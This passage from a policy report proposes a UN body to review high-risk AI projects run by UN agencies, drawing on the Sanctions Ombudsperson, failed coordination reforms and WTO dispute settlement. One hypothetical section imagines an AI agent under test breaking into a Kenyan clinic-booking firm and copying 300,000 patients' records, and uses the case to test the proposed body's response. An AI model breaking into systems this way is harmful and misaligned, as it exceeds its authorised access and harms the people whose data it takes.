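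| Sri Lanka and Myanmar | None over agencies | Each agency its own | Many | Only the Secretary-General | Mostly voluntary | Little coordination |
| UNOCT | Its own trust fund | Its own staff | Many | Nobody | Voluntary | Coordination among security agencies |
| UNAIDS | Small shared budget | Secretariat only | A joint board plus each agency's own | Joint board, shared budget only | Voluntary | Coordination, mainly in Geneva |
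| UN Women | Its own budget | Its own staff | Many | Nobody | Voluntary | Collation, some coordination |
| UN's AI bodies | None | Borrowed staff | Many | Nobody | Existing budgets, donations | Collation |
| Sanctions Ombudsperson | None | Very little | One, the Security Council | Recommendation stands unless overridden | Dues | Integration |

The Ombudsperson, who reviews requests to come off the Security Council's terrorism list, has the clearest record despite having no programme money. By September 2024, the sanctions committee had granted 71 of the 102 requests that had completed the process, taking 66 people and 28 organisations off the list (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). The committee could overturn the Ombudsperson's recommendations, but UNOCT noted before the mandate's renewal in June 2024 that it had never done so.

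The decision rule probably explains much of this. When the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or one member refers the question to the full Council, so states that oppose the removal have to act.

That is still a narrow success. The Ombudsperson answers a yes-or-no question for a committee that already controls the list, and no agency loses a grant as a result. Some names would have come off the list anyway, since the committee removed four people before their reviews had finished.

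It is hard to separate the effects of different features in the other seven cases because the features occur together. All seven had many governing boards, and nobody in any of them could redirect another agency's earmarked money, so it is impossible to say which did more harm. The pilots also had extra money, UNAIDS had a single disease to fight, and Sri Lanka was at war. The few near-successes are supported by little evidence, such as one interviewee's account of UNAIDS's needle policy. It is clearer that better guidance was not enough. The UNSDG System-Wide Evaluation Office concluded that the coordinator reform had relied too heavily on new inter-agency guidance, which was necessary but could not overcome the structural barriers.

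### The design and the evidence for it

The proposed AI body would be small, reviewing the riskiest AI systems that UN agencies support and paying for some of them. It would cover systems that identify people, decide who receives public money, or serve police or soldiers. Agencies would run everything else as they do now. The full version would need a treaty, because WHO, ITU and UNESCO have their own founding treaties and the General Assembly cannot give them orders.

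In the table below, "well supported" means that several cases support a conclusion and none clearly contradicts it. "Suggestive" means that one good case or several indirect ones support it. A "guess" is based on reasoning but no case.

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff who answer to one head | Suggestive |
| A pooled fund that pays out only by joint decision | Well supported as a way to get agencies working together |
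| Running costs paid from dues | Suggestive |
| One board for all three portfolios | A guess |
| Few clearances, silence as consent, an arbiter with a deadline | Suggestive |
| A rights objection that holds a project until the agency answers in writing | Suggestive |
| A formal link to military AI | A guess |
| A yearly count of decisions changed | A guess |

The body's security, development and human rights specialists would work for one head, who hires them, appraises them and decides on their promotion. Under dual accountability, UN country heads have mostly answered in practice to their own agency. Cape Verde's joint office and the Indian villages both did better with a single superior. Canada, which has one ministry for diplomacy, trade and aid, offers a little more evidence for this. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of Diplomacy, Trade and International Assistance Coherence in the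 Asia-Pacific Branch* found that staff from the three fields frequently worked together on joint files. But the ministry was evaluating itself, and staff can work together on a file without one side's findings changing the other's decisions.

The body should employ these people itself rather than borrow them from other agencies. UN agencies can already host one another's staff under existing arrangements, but they rarely do. Borrowed staff also return to an employer whose grants they may have obstructed.

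The human rights staff would be able to publish their findings without the head's approval, because the one public UN statement that accused both sides in Sri Lanka came from an official whom nobody in New York could overrule.

The leaders of the security, development and human rights portfolios would have to agree before the body's fund paid anybody. The pilots showed that agencies join a common programme when that is the only way to get the money. Britain's Conflict Pool, which the defence, foreign and aid ministries managed together, was closer to this design. In its *Evaluation of the inter-departmental Conflict Pool* (2012), the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, Britain's aid watchdog, found useful local results, cumbersome management and little strategic effect. Devex reported that staff were often confused about where the pool should concentrate.

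ICAI advised the ministries to keep setting strategy and allocating money jointly, but to simplify how they managed the projects afterwards. The AI fund should do the same. Three people would decide together whether to fund a project, and one agency would then run it without taking every invoice back to a committee.

A pooled fund can't do much if most of the money bypasses it. Weinlich and Zollinger made this point in IDOS's *Lessons from Delivering as One* (2012), when about two thirds of agencies' funding was earmarked, and suggested that states ask agencies to refuse earmarked money outside their strategic focus. The AI body's rule would be narrower, since agencies could still accept an earmarked grant for a system on the body's list but could not sign until the review had finished. This rule matters more than the fund, and nobody has tried it in the UN.

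Membership dues would pay for the head, the reviewers and the arbiter, while the fund would depend on donors. Sixty people at $200,000 each, including offices and travel, would cost $12 million a year, or about 0.35 per cent of the UN's 2026 regular budget. UNOCT and the coordinators' offices show how much donors can influence or underfund an office that depends on their gifts. There is less evidence that dues solve this problem. Dues paid for UNOCT's human rights officers, which protected them from donors but gave them no power over projects. States also pay their dues late, so the body would need a reserve of at least six months' costs.

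One board of states would approve the body's programme and budget across all three portfolios. There is good evidence against having many boards, including the duplicate plans in the pilot countries and the dozens of congressional committees that oversaw the US Department of Homeland Security. No UN body has a single board for security, development and human rights to learn from. The nuclear agency's board comes closest, but it does not cover human rights. A single board might also fill up with development officials, since most governments came to the Geneva Dialogue wanting help with skills and computing power. The body could limit that by sending projects to the board only with their security and human rights reviews attached.

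Suppose a project needs clearance from six offices and each approves nine times in ten. The chance that all six approve is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If eight in ten failures happen because the office did not reply, counting silence as consent after a fixed date raises each office's approval rate to 98 per cent and the chance of clearing all six to 89 per cent. Under the same rule, a project that needs only three clearances, one for each portfolio, has a 94 per cent chance.

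The probabilities are invented, but states do sometimes leave letters unanswered. In the two cases the Ombudsperson completed in the six months to September 2024, seven states did not reply at all. Both cases still ended on time because they followed a timetable.

Treating silence as consent is riskier with a human rights office that has lost 300 jobs than with a finance department, because the office may not have had anyone free to read the file. The body should therefore employ its own human rights reviewers, so that somebody always reads it, and publish a list of the projects that went ahead because an office had not replied.

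If the reviewers and the agency still disagree, a named arbiter would decide within 21 days. Weinlich and Zollinger wanted the resident coordinator to have this role in each country, but the pilots barely tested the idea. For AI, the arbiter should instead be an outsider who runs no projects and raises no money.

### How one state could block a ruling, and how that changed

An arbiter cannot settle a dispute if the losing side can refuse the ruling. Governments have already solved this problem once, in trade. Until 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute became binding only if every member state, including the loser, agreed to adopt it. *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body* (Van den Bossche, 2021) describes how losing states refused more and more often from the early 1980s.

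The World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, reversed the old rule, under which the losing party could block a ruling by objecting to it. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it. Consensus exists when no member present formally objects, so the winning party can ensure that the ruling stands by objecting to its rejection. Trade lawyers call this reverse consensus, and it makes adoption almost automatic.

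The same rule governs the creation of a panel. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to examine extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). An objection can block only the first request, so if Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel will be created unless every member present, Brazil included, agrees to stop it.

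For about two decades this worked well. By October 2021 the members had adopted 235 panel reports and 148 reports from the Appellate Body, the seven judges who hear appeals. Van den Bossche reports that states complied in more than 80 per cent of the disputes where they had to withdraw or amend a measure. He sat on the Appellate Body for ten years and is proud of it, but the counts are public and can be checked.

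But the drafters left a gap, because states appoint the judges by ordinary consensus and any one state can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some judges, but members later filled those seats. The Trump administration blocked the filling of every vacancy, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*.

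That also let losing states block panel rulings by appealing, because members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court without judges stays pending indefinitely. Members adopted only one report between December 2019 and October 2021. New disputes fell from 39 in 2018 to five in 2020, though the pandemic may explain part of the drop. The United States itself appealed in February 2026 against a ruling on its own tax credits, according to Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. In November, 132 members asked for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States refused.

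The American complaint that the judges created obligations states had never accepted deserves consideration. The United States listed 56 examples in October 2026, but most of the large trading powers disagree. Still, reverse consensus had made a bad ruling nearly impossible to reject, and members could not correct one by changing the rules because that required ordinary consensus. Blocking appointments was the only strong means of pressure left to a dissatisfied state.

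The AI body should copy the default and close the gap:

- The arbiter's ruling takes effect after 14 days unless two thirds of the board vote to overturn it. This is easier than reverse consensus, so that states which dislike a ruling can attack the ruling and leave the arbiter's post alone.
- The arbiter stays in office until a successor arrives, and a deputy can act.
- If the board has not filled a vacancy within 90 days, the president of the International Court of Justice does so. WTO panels already have a fallback like this, since the organisation's Director-General picks the panellists when the parties cannot agree within 20 days.
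- No appeal suspends a ruling.

The WTO and Ombudsperson cases provide good evidence for reverse consensus, but the override and the protected appointment are guesses about what would have kept the WTO's dispute system working.

### Objections, armies and a yearly count

The human rights office, or the body's own human rights staff, could file a one- or two-page objection naming the harm, the people at risk and the evidence. The agency would have 21 days to answer each point in writing, and the disputed part of the project would stop until it did, while the rest went ahead. If the office was not satisfied, the arbiter would decide. Security staff could object in the same way, though they usually have other means of getting attention.

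The steps add up to 86 days: 30 for the reviews, 21 for the answer, 21 for the arbiter and 14 for the board. A mistaken objection would therefore delay a sound project by about 12 weeks, whereas under a veto it would stop the project altogether. Answering in writing is a modest requirement, but in Sri Lanka it would have made officials record, while the evidence was fresh, why they thought the casualty figures were unreliable. The office could withhold names and sources, and the arbiter could see them in confidence.

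The link to military AI would begin with a question on every application about whether the armed forces could obtain the system or its data. If they could, the security reviewer would have to find out on what terms, and the body could send its conclusions to the states discussing military AI as well as to the civilian Dialogue. Governments won't readily answer. After 15 years, the Ombudsperson's office has only 22 agreements or arrangements with states for access to classified information, and states are less willing to share secrets about their weapons than about a suspect. Malanjum advises signing such agreements before a case begins, because the strict timetable leaves little opportunity later.

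Every year the body would publish how many objections it had received, how many had changed a project or a budget, and how many the arbiter had rejected and why. The Ombudsperson's running total shows that this is possible. It is unclear whether publishing these figures would improve anything. Offices might file easy objections to raise their numbers, and agencies might write bad first drafts so that their revisions looked like improvements. An outside evaluator should reread a sample of the files each year and judge whether the changes were real.

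### The face-matching request, decided three times

Suppose the body's job is to collect reports. UNDP's director signs for the whole package in the fifth week. The body's database lists the project under digital identity and the human rights office's findings a few entries further down. The welfare office starts paying widows, and the police start searching. If each search returns about 80 false matches, 50 searches a day would produce about 4,000 wrong names. Although everybody has followed the rules, the former rebel commanders stop handing in weapons when they learn that the police have their fighters' faces.

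**A coordinator without powers.** The resident coordinator hears about the error rates from a human rights adviser and calls the country team together in the third week. UNDP's director agrees that the concerns are serious, but headquarters wants the grant and the donor wants the package. The peace mission is divided. The coordinator needs the government to sign the next Cooperation Framework, and so puts the objection to the minister in a private letter. In the twentieth week UNDP signs, with four new paragraphs on safeguards and a promise that the police will follow guidelines. The widows have waited 15 weeks longer for nearly the same system. A very persuasive coordinator might have done better, particularly if the donor's ambassador was willing to listen.

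Under the proposed design, UNDP registers the project on day 1, and the reviewers start work at the same time. By day 30 the development reviewer supports the welfare payments. The human rights reviewer objects to the police searches and to using the system on the minority without a new test. The security reviewers disagree with each other, so their single opinion records both the mediators' warning and the police advisers' case.

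UNDP answers by day 51. It accepts the new test but argues that the donor wants both functions. On day 72 the arbiter rules that UN money may pay for the welfare function alone, and that any police access to the register ends the payments. The board lets the ruling stand. On day 86 the donor still has 96 days to change the terms of the grant.

Somebody now has a reason to work out the rest. If the welfare function alone costs $22 million, the other $8 million of the grant could register the two million people missing from the identity register, at $4 each. But many of them live where the police once used the register to find and detain people, so the mediators would want the ban on police access in force before anybody collected a photograph.

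The test on minority faces matters too. If 200,000 of the 600,000 claimants belong to the minority, and the system wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the majority, it would turn away 10,000 people from the minority and 4,000 from the majority. Ten officials, seeing 30 people a day each, could see all 14,000 in about nine working weeks. The arbiter could require the welfare ministry to hire these officials before the system starts.

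The design makes a better outcome much more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The government can still buy the police function on credit. With these figures, doing so would cost $18 million and put a $30 million grant at risk, so the government would probably hesitate, but it might go ahead if it were frightened by attacks on its checkpoints. If the donor refused to change the grant, the body's fund would have to provide $22 million, which a new fund might not have.

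### An AI agent that breaks in abroad

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the servers of a Kenyan clinic-booking firm and copies 300,000 patients' records. This would resemble the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, except that the victims would be poorer.

The body's security staff would ask whether the agent was still running and who else was exposed. Its development staff would know which UN health projects used the Kenyan firm or the American company's agents, and its human rights staff would press for the patients to be told. Working for one head, they could produce a single set of requests within days. The body could also use the security finding in its development spending, by stopping its own payments to projects that relied on the agent until the company had fixed the fault.

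Eighty-six days would be far too long for this. The head would need the power to suspend payments for 14 days without anyone else's approval, and the arbiter would confirm or end the suspension.

The design gives the body no power to inspect the company's laboratory, demand its logs or order compensation. The body would depend on what the company chose to disclose, as the UN's scientific panel did. The patients' claims would go to Kenyan or American courts. If the company was testing the agent for an army, the body could take up the case only through that military link, and the government concerned could decline to answer. Preventing the next break-in would require a regulator with powers over companies, and the UN's coherence reforms provide almost no evidence about how to build one.

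### Would states accept it, and would it work?

States refused even a joint board for the New York agencies in 2017, and the United States rejects UN authority over AI altogether, so states would probably refuse most of the full design in 2027. The WTO is an example of when they do accept binding procedures. According to Van den Bossche, governments negotiated its dispute system to deal with the United States' growing habit of settling trade disputes on its own terms. Washington gave other governments a similar motive in 2026 when it took Anthropic's best model offline for everyone. The United States gained no such motive, and one unhappy member can do serious damage, as happened with the WTO's appeals body.

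The design is more limited than it may seem. It would bind UN agencies when they spend money on certain AI systems, but it would not license models or inspect states. A government could therefore accept it without giving up any control over its own companies.

This limit partly answers the worry that lessons from country teams may not apply to a global regulator. They mostly don't, because a country team spends money that the government can decline, whereas a regulator restrains companies that would rather not be regulated. The evidence is good enough for a body that reviews and funds projects. Aviation, medicines and nuclear inspection are better guides for adding powers over AI companies.

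The case for overlap is stronger for finding dangers than for making decisions, because offices that look separately are less likely to all miss the same danger. The human rights office in Geneva and the scientific panel should therefore stay outside the new body and keep their own sources, and only the decision would be made jointly.

The worry that integration will silence human rights is the hardest to answer. In Sri Lanka the officials with the most influence favoured restraint, and at UNOCT funding went mainly to security. An arbiter might come to share the views of whichever office supplied the most files. The right to publish, the right to hold disputed projects and posts paid from dues would each help, but the human rights office now has only the right to publish when it comes to other agencies' AI projects. Even with a strong default rule behind the Ombudsperson's office, Malanjum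 was still asking states in 2024 to make it more independent. If the full design proved impossible, a human rights office outside the body with the right to hold projects would be safer than an office inside the body without that right.

### A version that needs no treaty

When the WTO's appeals body stopped working, some members went round the blockage. In March 2020, 16 of them announced that they would settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, which the existing rules allowed. By October 2021 the arrangement had 25 parties, though none had yet used it, and in November 2026 members were still urging others to join. Willing UN agencies could do much the same by signing an agreement with five parts:

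1. Each agency registers any AI system on the agreed list before it signs a contract or accepts a grant.
2. It answers a human rights or security objection in writing within 21 days, and does not sign in the meantime.
3. An outside arbiter, whom the agencies have chosen in advance, gives an opinion within another 21 days.
4. An agency that rejects the opinion publishes its reasons.
5. The Secretary-General reports each year how many projects changed.

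The Secretary-General could order the Secretariat's own offices to take part, including the human rights office, UNOCT and the political department. UNDP and the other agencies would have to volunteer. The General Assembly could help at the review in September 2027 by asking agencies to respond in writing to the scientific panel's findings. Resolution 79/325 only encourages them to consider those findings.

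Five or six staff could run this for little more than $1 million a year. In the face-matching case UNDP could still take the $30 million and publish a weak explanation, and the government could still connect the police. The outcome would depend largely on the donor, so the agreement should invite donors to sign too and to promise to hold an offer open while an objection is pending. A promise to wait six weeks would hardly burden a donor, and it would remove UNDP's best reason for hurrying.

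Agencies may well refuse to sign a voluntary agreement. When the evaluators of the coordinator reform asked them to share their workplans and fundraising plans with country teams, only half agreed without reservations. But two or three agencies and one large donor would be enough to begin. If after two years they had answered 40 objections without changing any project, governments would have records showing why the voluntary agreement was too weak.
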